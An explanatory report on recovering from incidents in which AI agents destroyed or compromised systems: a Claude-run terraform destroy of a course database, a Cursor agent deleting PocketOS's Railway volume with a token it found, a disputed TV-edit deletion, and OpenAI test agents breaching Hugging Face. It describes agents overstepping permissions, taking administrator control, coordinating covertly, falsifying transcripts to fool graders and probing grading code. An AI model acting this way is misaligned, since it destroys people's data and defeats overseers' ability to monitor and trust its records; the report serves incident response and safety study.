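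AWS announced the option to keep automated backups in *Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion* (2018), but Grigorev told Rootly that the default, which is to delete them, was completely new to him. This is partly excusable, because AWS's help article *How do I delete Amazon RDS resources?* states that RDS keeps the automated backups after a deletion and doesn't mention the setting. Terraform has the same default as AWS's deletion request. In GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, an engineer called the default surprising and warned that it would hit people "in the worst way at the worst time".

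AWS also makes a final snapshot unless the deletion request disables it. Support said the request was to delete everything, so Grigorev's configuration presumably disabled the final snapshot, though he does not mention the setting.

### A copy only the provider could see

On its deletion page, AWS tells customers who have deleted a database by mistake to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". This suggests that AWS keeps some deleted databases for a short time, as in a soft delete, but customers can't see or restore them. AWS doesn't guarantee recovery, and the page for its China regions omits the sentence.

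In the Hacker News discussion *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), a commenter who said he had worked at AWS for many years called Grigorev extremely lucky. In his experience, AWS could almost never recover deleted customer data, by design, because customers who delete data want to know it is gone. He found it a little concerning that AWS had recovered Grigorev's data. Another commenter replied that accidental deletions are common and that providers often hide data first and destroy it about 30 days later. A hidden copy helps people who delete data by mistake, but it also keeps data that somebody deleted on purpose, perhaps at a student's request, for longer than they think.

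The former employee also wondered whether support had simply helped Grigorev find an ordinary final snapshot, but a short-lived copy held by AWS is a better explanation. Customers can normally see their final snapshots, support told Grigorev that all of his were gone, and recovering the copy took an internal team most of a day. AWS does not appear to have confirmed this explanation publicly. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, also held its own backups.

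Another AWS customer recovered only part of his data. In *Accidentally destroyed prod RDS via mis-configured Terraform*, a question on AWS's community forum, he described losing a production database in 2025 after Terraform applied changes without asking for confirmation. Someone had turned off automated backups and hard-coded the setting that skips the final snapshot. The only remaining copy was a manual snapshot from 6 March, which restored successfully but lacked four months of data. Two community members replied that nobody could recover the rest without backups, and one added that AWS held no hidden copies. Neither answer was based on a search by AWS, and the customer had not yet opened a support ticket. Given the six-day window, he had good reason to ask support anyway.

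Anyone in this position should open a ticket the same day and include the database's identifier, its region, the time of the deletion and any backup events still in the log. Support staff need these details to know what to look for.

### Rebuilding the servers and restoring the submissions

Grigorev started rebuilding while AWS was still looking into the snapshot. `terraform destroy` does not change the configuration, so the user can run `terraform apply` to recreate the infrastructure, as HashiCorp explains. Grigorev writes that the rebuild went relatively quickly, and he also merged several load balancers into one along the way.

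The configuration worked as a recovery record because nobody needed the original servers back. A new load balancer with the same settings does the same job as the old one, even if its identifier and address are different. But the configuration contains only what people wrote in it, so a change made by hand in the AWS console would be missing from the rebuilt version. An old state file can help recover such a change, because it also holds a cached copy of each object's settings. The archive from Grigorev's old computer should still have contained such a file.

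Rebuilding the infrastructure could not restore students' homework, because the configuration describes a database server but not the rows inside it. The new database Grigorev created while he waited was empty. The submissions came from thousands of separate decisions by students, so no program could reconstruct them from the configuration.

Grigorev needed both records to finish the repair. Once AWS had released the snapshot, he used Terraform to create a database from it. A restored RDS database has a new address, so it is easy to connect the application to the wrong place. Grigorev also had an empty database, and he took care not to confuse the two when he deleted it. If he had left the platform connected to the empty one, it could have accepted new homework while all the old work was missing.

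When he then checked the data, the table of homework answers, `courses_answer`, contained 1,943,200 rows, and all the assignments were visible on the site. He does not give an earlier count for comparison or say when AWS made the snapshot. If it was the 2 AM backup, up to 21 hours of submissions could be missing, in a week when participants in one course were working through their final modules, and the row count would still look about right. The time of the newest submission would be a better check, since a gap between it and 11 PM would give a rough idea of how much work to ask students to resubmit.

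If AWS had found nothing, the data from the older courses would have been lost permanently, Grigorev wrote. He was already thinking through a recovery plan for the active data engineering course, because its participants were easy to reach and many of them presumably still had their recent work.

### What the new safeguards give a responder

Grigorev made several changes while he waited. Some make another deletion less likely, and others would give a person more to work with when recovering from one.

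Grigorev moved the Terraform state to S3, AWS's file storage service, so that it no longer depends on one laptop. A responder on any computer with access can now find out which real objects Terraform manages. To see the state from before a mistake, they would also need S3 to keep old versions of the file. He turned this on for his backups but doesn't say whether he did so for the state.

Grigorev also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. Terraform's version, `prevent_destroy`, rejects any plan that would destroy the protected object. But HashiCorp warns that Terraform does not save this rule in the state, so the protection disappears if somebody removes the object's entry from the configuration. That is a weakness in a folder where an agent may unpack old files over current ones. In *Prevent_destroy with apply*, a thread nurhun started on HashiCorp's forum, someone replied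 that only a rule in an external system gives sure protection. AWS's own setting is such a rule, and it works the same whatever files are in the Terraform folder. AWS turns it on by default for databases created in the console, but Grigorev had created his with Terraform. He acknowledges that someone could still switch it off from the command line. That would take a separate request, which would help a responder establish whether the deletion was one mistake or two steps.

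Claude is no longer allowed to run Terraform commands or write files in this work. It produces a plan, which Grigorev reviews before running the commands himself. The plan lists what will be deleted while he can still object, and if something goes wrong, the person doing the repair will have seen that list. This relies on careful reading, since in February he saw `terraform destroy` before it ran and thought it made sense.

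The new backups would make the most difference after another deletion. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform does not manage. He told Rootly that a nightly job exports the latest backup to S3 as ordinary files, and that a script can rebuild a database from them on his own computer. A responder could read the students' work without RDS, or look up one student's answers without restoring the whole platform. However, the files are in the same AWS account as everything else. S3 keeps previous versions of deleted files, but an agent with full rights to the account could delete those too. One Hacker News commenter recommended S3's Object Lock in compliance mode, which blocks deletion until a set date.

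The last change is a nightly restore test. At about 3 AM, an automated job creates a new database from the 2 AM backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second job runs a query such as `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM email`, which counts the rows in one table. If the check passes, the job stops the new database and deletes the one from the night before. Grigorev then has a recent copy that he can start when he needs it. A responder could use it to look up what a record contained before an agent changed it, but only if they notice the change before the next test replaces the copy. If an agent corrupts some grades on Monday afternoon and nobody notices until Wednesday, the copy will contain the corrupted grades and the responder will need an older backup.

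A successful count shows that AWS could restore the backup, that the database started and that the table could be read. It would not detect any of the following:

- Missing rows, unless the job compares the count with an expected number. Grigorev describes no such comparison, and counting an empty table also succeeds.
- Damage to other tables. The count of `email` would be the same if `courses_answer` were empty.
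- Wrong values, which leave the number of rows unchanged.
- An application that cannot use the restored database, for example because it has the wrong address or password.

The job could catch more if each night it saved the row count of every table and the time of the newest submission, then compared them with the previous night's.

Even a thorough restore test would not have warned Grigorev that AWS would delete the backup along with the database, as it did at 11 PM that day in February. The 2 AM backup was probably sound, so the test would have passed that morning. But the test would also have left a restored copy. If that copy had been outside the Terraform state, he could have started it that night, without the day's submissions, instead of waiting for AWS.

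## PocketOS and a Swedish television series: rebuilding from records outside the backups

Jer Crane had less time than Grigorev, who could leave his course platform offline for a day while AWS looked for a copy of the database. Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On the morning after an agent deleted its database, renters were arriving to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane and his customers started rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The hosting company recovered the original database about two days after the deletion. By then, PocketOS was running on an older copy with rebuilt entries added.

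In October 2026 a Swedish production company faced re-editing a television series from the raw footage after losing the finished edit.

### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software. The agent found a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The deletion required an API token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes.

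The agent sent one `volumeDelete` request with the ID of the volume that held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, and Crane quotes a warning in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". He restored the newest copy he could reach, which was three months old. His customers could then work again, but without any reservations or new accounts from those three months.

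Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, which agrees with Crane's reference to a Friday afternoon. Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), places it a day later. Anyone choosing a restore point needs the right day, because a copy made on Saturday would already lack the data.

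The logged request identified the exact volume, which a hosting company needs to know before it can search for copies. The agent also wrote in its confession that it had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume, a claim worth verifying.

### Where the missing bookings still existed

Crane spent the Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from calendar integrations, confirmation emails and the payment histories at Stripe, which processes card payments. These records survived because they were outside the system the agent could damage. Deleting the database, for example, does not delete the confirmation emails that renters have already received.

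A made-up booking, with no details taken from PocketOS, illustrates how much these sources can supply. Real integrations differ in what they copy.

On 10 April, Ruth Keller reserves a mid-size car online, from 9:00 on Saturday 25 April to 9:00 the following Tuesday. The price is $180, and she pays a $60 deposit with her husband's card. The software emails her a confirmation and adds an entry to the rental company's calendar. On 20 April she phones to say she will come at 11:00. A clerk changes the booking, which updates the calendar but sends no new email. The clerk also assigns her a particular car and writes a note that the company has agreed to waive the second-driver fee. The database is lost on 24 April.

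| Field | Stripe payment | Calendar entry | Confirmation email | What staff can restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renter | Her husband's name | R. Keller | Ruth Keller | Ruth Keller |
| Email address | Only if the payment page asked for it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick-up | No | Saturday, 11:00 | Saturday, 9:00 | Probably 11:00 |
| Return | No | Tuesday, 9:00 | Tuesday, 9:00 | Tuesday, 9:00 |
| Type of car | No | Mid-size | Mid-size | Mid-size |
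| Total price | No | No | $180 | $180 |
| Paid so far | $60 | No | $60 | $60 |
| Assigned car | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Waived fee | No | No | No | Nothing |

Staff can calculate the balance of $120 from the email and the payment, although neither includes it. The result is right only if nobody changed the price after 10 April. Stripe is the better source for the amount paid, because it would also show any later refund.

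The two pick-up times conflict. The email shows the arrangement on the day the software sent it, while the calendar entry changes with the booking, so 11:00 is probably the more recent time. If the calendar shows the entry was last edited on 20 April, that supports 11:00. On a busy Saturday morning, the clerk can skip this check and have the car ready by 9:00, which works in either case.

### Cancellations, unpaid holds and staff notes

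Some bookings are harder to recover than Ruth Keller's. Suppose another renter cancelled by phone and the company kept the deposit. The payment and confirmation email would look the same as for a live booking. The calendar entry should be gone, but it could also be missing because the calendar failed to update. Stripe would show a cancellation only if the company had refunded the money. If staff wrongly treat the booking as live, a car sits idle for a few days.

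An unpaid hold carries the opposite risk. When a regular customer reserves a van by phone and plans to pay on arrival, there is no payment record and perhaps no email. If the hold isn't in the calendar either, staff may rent the van to someone else and discover the mistake when the first customer turns up.

Notes and informal promises may exist only in the memory of the clerk who made them. The rental company should ask its staff about them on the first day, before they forget, and write down who remembered what. Crane knew the software and had database access, but he could not have supplied this information because it was the clerks who knew the renters.

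### Matching the records

Once staff have the three sets of records, they need to work out which payment, calendar entry and email belong to the same booking. This is easy if the software wrote its own booking number into all three. Adding that number takes a developer very little work, and it lets staff rebuild the booking without the database.

Without a shared number, staff must combine weaker clues. A $60 payment at 14:02 and an email confirming a $60 deposit at 14:03 probably belong together, especially if the Stripe record has the same email address. Names are less reliable, since searching Stripe for Ruth Keller would not find a payment in her husband's name. If two renters paid $60 in the same minute, a person should compare the candidates before linking any records.

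Matching should start with the next pick-ups, and the calendar is the best place to find them. Stripe lists payments by charge date, so a deposit from February may belong to a renter who is already at the counter.

Totals are a poor check on the result because payments with no calendar entry offset entries with no payment. Suppose the weekend has 40 deposits and 43 calendar entries. The difference could come from three unpaid holds, or from eight unpaid holds and five cancellations with kept deposits (40 − 5 + 8 = 43). Staff need to list the payments with no calendar entry and the entries with no payment, then resolve each one separately.

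PocketOS had a similar mismatch in its own accounts. Stripe kept billing rental companies that had signed up within the past 90 days, but they had no accounts in the restored database. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. Stripe could supply each company's billing details, but not its fleet or reservations. Anyone recreating an account would also have to link it to the existing Stripe customer, because an ordinary new sign-up could start a second subscription.

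### The copy Railway still had

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Crane wrongly suspected either that Railway knew it couldn't and was working out how to say so, or that it had no way to recover data at this level.

According to Leib, Crane posted on the Sunday that Cooper had "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. Cooper told ABC News that the restore came 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message from Crane about the recovery dated 27 April, a Monday, and a difference in time zones may explain the discrepancy. The two men connected roughly two days after the deletion, so most of the delay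 came before anyone with the necessary access started the restore. It is unclear why they took so long to connect, since Crane's own post quotes an earlier public reply in which Cooper said the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers can schedule their own backups, and Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case hardware or a whole data centre fails, whether or not the customer has scheduled any. The agent's request set off a cascading delete, which removes a record and the records that depend on it, and this made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface. Crane was in much the same position as Grigorev with AWS's hidden snapshot.

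Railway's post says that PocketOS got back "all their data", but does not say what kind of backup the data came from or when Railway made it. A backup from Thursday night would lack Friday's bookings. Staff could also check the restored data against the Stripe records that Crane was using for the rebuild. If the last renter who paid a deposit before the deletion has a booking in the recovered database, the backup is probably recent enough. If the newest booking with a deposit is from Thursday, staff can work through the later payments by hand.

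Until that week, Abdelwahab writes, a volume deletion through the API took effect immediately, "with no way to undo it". Customers could not undo the deletion themselves, but Railway's staff could still restore a copy. A customer who assumed the data was gone would have had no reason to ask them to. It is more useful to ask a provider whether it holds any backup of the volume that customers cannot see, including copies it keeps for its own disaster recovery.

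### What the 48-hour delay changes

Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, during which a customer could cancel the deletion. It has now extended this soft delete to the API and delays the deletion of backups. Under the new rule, Crane could probably have recovered the database himself within minutes of noticing the loss.

The time limit is short for a small business. If an agent deletes a volume at 15:00 on a Friday, the limit expires at 15:00 on Sunday, and a company that closes for the weekend would not discover the loss until Monday. It would then depend again on backups and the provider's help.

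The delay also covers only the deletion of whole volumes or projects. An agent with the database password could delete every booking without deleting the volume, and Railway's delay would not apply. To recover the bookings, PocketOS would still need an earlier copy of the data or a database log.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's permissions could be limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token in effect gives full control. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious and that this token covered the whole account. Both agree that the agent's token gave it far more power than the domain work required. A second copy in another project of the same Railway account would not have been an independent backup, because the same token could have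 deleted it too.

### Merging the recovered data with the weekend's work

When Railway returned the database, PocketOS had the usual problem of later writes, but on a larger scale. Its customers had been working in the three-month-old copy since Saturday, adding rebuilt bookings and presumably taking new ones. Switching to the recovered database would erase that work, while keeping the copy would lose any data nobody had rebuilt. Neither Crane's post nor Railway's describes how PocketOS combined the two databases, so the following continues the invented example.

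Ruth Keller's original booking is number 5210. When staff rebuild it on Saturday in the old copy, it becomes number 3874, because numbering there resumes from where it stood in January. In the recovered database, 3874 belongs to a man who rented a car in February. A program that merges the two databases by booking number would overwrite his record with hers. If the program instead treats every weekend booking as new, she will have two bookings and two cars reserved. Staff therefore need a list that pairs each rebuilt booking with its original.

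For records that already existed in January, the old backup can show which side changed. The table compares one regular customer's details in three places. The "weekend database" is the January backup plus everything staff entered after the deletion.

| Field | January backup | Recovered database | Weekend database | Value to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number ends in | 101 | 188 | 101 | 188 |
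| Address | Elm Street | Elm Street | Oak Street | Oak Street |
| Agreed daily rate | $60 | $65 | $62 | A person decides |

The customer gave a new phone number sometime between January and the deletion, so the weekend database has only the old one. He moved house during the weekend, and only the weekend database has the new address. Both sides changed the daily rate, and no program can determine which figure the company wants. Always keeping the weekend value would get the address right but bring back the old phone number. Programmers call this comparison a three-way merge and use it to combine two people's edits to the same code. It requires an untouched copy of the January backup.

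Rebuilt entries need a separate rule when the databases are merged. Suppose a clerk had copied Ruth Keller's pick-up time from the email and entered 9:00. The recovered database has 11:00, and the January backup has no booking. The 9:00 is a less reliable copy of the original time, but it looks like a change made over the weekend. If staff have labelled it as rebuilt from an email, the recovered value can safely replace it. The merge must still keep the new information that she collected the car on Saturday and paid the remaining $120. Without labels, someone would need to review every rebuilt field again.

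The merge may also expose conflicts that staff can't resolve by choosing which values to keep. If they rented out a van that a regular customer had reserved by phone, the combined database will correctly show both bookings. One of the customers will need another vehicle or an apology, and probably a partial refund.

Before switching over, PocketOS would need to save the weekend database and turn off automatic emails and charges. In the recovered database, Ruth Keller has not yet collected her car. Software that acts on that record might send her a reminder or charge her for not showing up, even though she is already driving it.

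### The Challenge Sverige: a lost edit and two accounts of the cause

*The Challenge Sverige* is the Swedish version of an American competition show. The broadcaster TV4 had planned to start the new season on 22 November 2026, but in October the finished edit disappeared from a server at Mastiff, the production company. TV4 postponed the premiere to 2027.

Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, summarises the original report in the newspaper Aftonbladet. Aftonbladet's unnamed sources said that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the whole project beyond recovery. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet as saying that several hundred days of work were gone and several hundred people would have to work on the replacement.

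TV4's explanation changed, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The broadcaster first described a technical failure and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Mia Lindqvist, its programme director, then said the cause was not an AI agent acting on its own and the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. Later, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI". Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

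Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* states that Lindqvist did not entirely rule out AI. That fits her first statement, which left open the possibility that a person had been directing an agent, but not TV4's later one. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the investigation found human error, with no AI involved.

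The public evidence cannot settle the dispute. Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, and TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* points out. A server log might show which account deleted the files and when. But if an agent was using an employee's login, the log could show the employee's name whether the employee or the agent deleted them. Only the agent's session transcript or the program's own records would show which one did.

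The repair depends more on the failed backup and the surviving footage than on who deleted the edit. TV4 has not explained how the backup failed. It may have stopped running, never included the project, or failed during the restore. If the restore failed, a specialist might still recover some data from the damaged copy.

### What an edit decision list could restore

An edit consists largely of choices about existing material. An edit decision list is a text file that records these choices. For each shot it gives the name of the source recording, the start and end of the part the editor used, its place in the finished programme, and the type of transition, such as a cut or a dissolve. Two invented entries might contain the following:

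| Source recording | Start in source | End in source | Start in programme | End in programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM3_0412 | 10:14:22:05 | 10:14:26:15 | 00:00:00:00 | 00:00:04:10 |
| CAM1_0409 | 10:14:26:20 | 10:14:29:20 | 00:00:04:10 | 00:00:07:10 |

The times are in hours, minutes, seconds and frames, at 25 frames per second. The first entry opens the programme with four seconds and ten frames from camera 3. The second follows with three seconds from camera 1.

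Editing software can read such a list, find each recording by its name and time code, and put the shots back in order. Without the list, an editor must watch the raw footage again, choose the moments and decide how long to hold each one. The list already contains most of those decisions, so the software can assemble the pictures in a small fraction of the time. The footage and the list work together like an old database backup and a log of later changes.

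The list is also small. An hour-long episode with a cut every three seconds has 1,200 shots. At about 80 characters per entry, the list takes up less than 100 kilobytes, small enough to email after every working day. The finished episode may take up tens of gigabytes.

Even a complete list would not be enough to restore a finished programme, because traditional lists contain little or nothing about colour correction, the sound mix, graphics or complicated effects. The editing program's own project file normally holds much more of this, though it may still depend on separate files for music and titles. The recordings must also have kept their original names and time codes, or the software cannot find the right shots.

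Which project files survived at Mastiff is not public. According to Örn, the newspaper's sources said the entire project was gone, and TV4's spokesman said everything would have to be edited from scratch. Both statements suggest the team had no usable list or project file on the server. Copies could still exist elsewhere, because editing programs often save them automatically on the editor's own computer, and editors commonly send lists or project files to the people who handle sound and colour.

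A viewing copy would help too. With the premiere about a month away, someone at TV4 may well have received episodes for approval. Even a low-quality video shows the order and length of every shot, so an editor could rebuild the cut by matching the pictures to the raw footage. If the copy also displays the source time codes on screen, as review copies sometimes do, the editor can use them to find each shot.

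## The Hugging Face break-in: more logs than people could read

The people re-editing *The Challenge Sverige* may have had no record of the lost cut. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had more records than anyone could read. Agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the company's production systems, and the records of the episode ran to more than a million entries. Some entries were missing, and the agents had falsified a few.

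The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its safeguards switched off.

### How two companies found they were investigating the same attack

The attack on Hugging Face's production systems lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company announced it on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know which model ran the agents. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

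OpenAI gives its account in a technical report from August 2026. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face.

OpenAI found the connection on 20 July. The agents had been storing files in someone's account on an outside service, and those files included Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI reported the credentials, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account, and the name of one of OpenAI's servers, during its investigation. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement the next day.

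OpenAI's responders had preserved the stored files as well as arranging for their removal. If they had only deleted everything the agents had uploaded, they would have destroyed the evidence that led them to Hugging Face. Comparing a credential or a server name is quick, and neither company had to understand the agents' behaviour first.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble earlier. On 27 June, staff on duty traced an alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal server as an improvised message board. They advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. Testing resumed on 7 July.

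Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. The staff on duty had noticed the board two weeks before the attack, so OpenAI had a record of it but failed to pass it on and act on it.

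### Machines, credentials, data and leftovers

Before they could finish the repairs, responders at both companies had to find out which machines the agents had touched, which credentials they had seen, what data they had read and what they had left behind. The table draws on OpenAI's August report, which gave more details than Hugging Face's July disclosure.

| What responders had to establish | Hugging Face | OpenAI's research systems |
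|---|---|---|
| Machines touched | 41 workers (programs that process datasets), full control of at least one machine running them, and access to connected clusters | Full control of at least one machine, then movement through connected systems |
| Credentials exposed | Keys to its private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging platform | 956 secrets from a central store, and a key for creating administrator credentials |
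| Data read | Private datasets, limited internal data and four private code repositories | No effect on customer data, according to OpenAI |
| Left behind | A program that fetched new commands every five seconds, a proposed change to private code, and copies of private data in public datasets | 22 administrator accounts, six running groups of containers, stored keys and a substituted software image |

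The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report any interference with that tool, but responders in this position have to ask whether they can trust both the machines and the monitoring records.

Hugging Face worked from a log of more than 17,000 events. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the total in the company's later timeline as 17,613 actions. Hugging Face used its log to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. But OpenAI held the agents' instructions and reasoning, and the messages in which they passed Hugging Face's credentials to each other, so Hugging Face did not have them.

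Each company therefore had information the other needed. For example, one agent encrypted a private 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public Hugging Face dataset. Someone looking at the uploads alone would see unreadable files. With the agent's transcript, Hugging Face could trace them to the private archive and learn whose data had left and which copies to remove. Organisations affected by later incidents, including those involving a Medicare portal and Anthropic's models, also depended on records that someone else held.

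### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

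The raw records were much larger, with about 20 million entries in the part of the server that contained the board. The investigators worked with the 1.2 million that began with "zz", the prefix agents used for their messages, and checked with an OpenAI researcher that the rest did not look like deliberate communication. More than a million of the "zz" entries were fragments of 5,855 files, because the agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it.

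They also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word. If each transcript had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. They ran twelve sweeps. In each one, the model searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to delete messages, and rated each relevant passage from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote reports. The investigators checked a small selection themselves, but the reports alone came to well over a thousand pages, and the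 investigators did not have time to read much of the output from several sweeps.

What they could conclude changed as OpenAI supplied more transcripts:

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Nothing with confidence, because they had little time and did not know how complete the data was |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The main kinds of message, but not how sophisticated the agents' coordination was |
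| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A detailed order of events, and that agents had falsified some transcript entries |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the break-in. To test whether these were enough, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators traced only three of those to an agent. OpenAI later traced six of the fifteen, and its own larger check suggested that those transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

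For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July containing the message board's address. This simpler search worked far better. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact actions that posted them and identified the probable author of another six. A search for known attack steps misses agents that took only unknown ones, but almost every agent involved had visited the board.

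### Missing entries and false ones

Even the larger set had gaps. Some agents' containers, the isolated environments in which they ran, reset during the test, and each reset erased the recent part of the transcript. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased the record of 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Other transcripts stopped too soon. One agent had started a background program that posted a message about three and a half hours after its transcript ended. A responder who assumed that nothing happened after the last entry would miss such a program.

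The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had checked a clock. In about 139,000 tests of this method, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error that large could lead someone to choose a backup made after the damage instead of before it.

Before OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, agents had held administrator rights over the server and could have altered old messages. The investigators thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. Messages from before 6 July had disappeared from the live server when OpenAI replaced it. OpenAI's timeline still gives exact times for some of them, so other records survived, perhaps in the storage OpenAI had preserved.

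The falsified entries are a more serious problem for anyone planning a repair. The agents believed an automated grader would read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain clear examples. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and a more careful falsification would have been harder to find.

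OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This seems to conflict with the investigators' account, because they found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI may mean different runs or a different set of logs, but its report does not explain the difference. The investigators' account is more specific and includes a count and an example of the altered output.

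In the Gemini and Replit incidents, the harness's record of a command was a good way to check the agent's account of it. If an agent can take control of the machine that runs its commands, responders also need a record from a machine it does not control. For this attack, Hugging Face's log of what reached its systems could be that record, at least for the period before the agents gained control of those systems.

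### When an AI model reads the logs

Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log with commercial AI models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Using it also kept the stolen credentials in the log on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours, and the company says such work would usually take days. It advises other companies to have a suitable model tested and ready before an incident.

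The outside investigators ran into the same kind of filter at OpenAI, which gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the filter. A small company might not have a powerful computer of its own or a supplier willing to make an exception.

Hugging Face does not describe how it checked the model's work. Wijk and colleagues report several failures in their own models' work. One AI agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified entries missed those made by the agent that had started the message board.

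They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change, titled "Draft: CI diagnostics", to a private Hugging Face code repository. The model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another AI agent suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

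A responder relying on such a summary could believe the change was a harmless test and leave it in place. According to OpenAI, the change never reached the live software, because someone closed the request and deleted the branch containing it. But people deciding what to remove need to know what a change does and who authorised it, and they can't learn either from an agent's label for its own work.

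GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they could not rule this out and doubted they would have noticed. Adjusting their prompts improved the results somewhat. They still thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though no human team could have covered the material in six days.

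Asking the model for lists is safer than asking it for a narrative. It can list every account an agent created, every credential it read and every file it uploaded, with the log location of each. A person or an ordinary program can then check each item against the live systems. This catches invented items but not omissions, so responders should also pick some log entries at random and check whether the list includes them.

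### How the explanations changed, and what the investigation left out

The companies' public statements changed over the following weeks. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. In its August report, OpenAI described the second model as a research prototype that it did not intend to release. According to Dubach, OpenAI also added that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. This correction widened the clean-up, because the owners of those accounts would also need to replace their credentials.

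The explanation of the motive changed too. In July, Fortune (2026) described agents searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were trying to learn how the grading program worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's August report still emphasises the search for solutions. A motive can suggest where to look first, but responders have to check everything the agents could reach.

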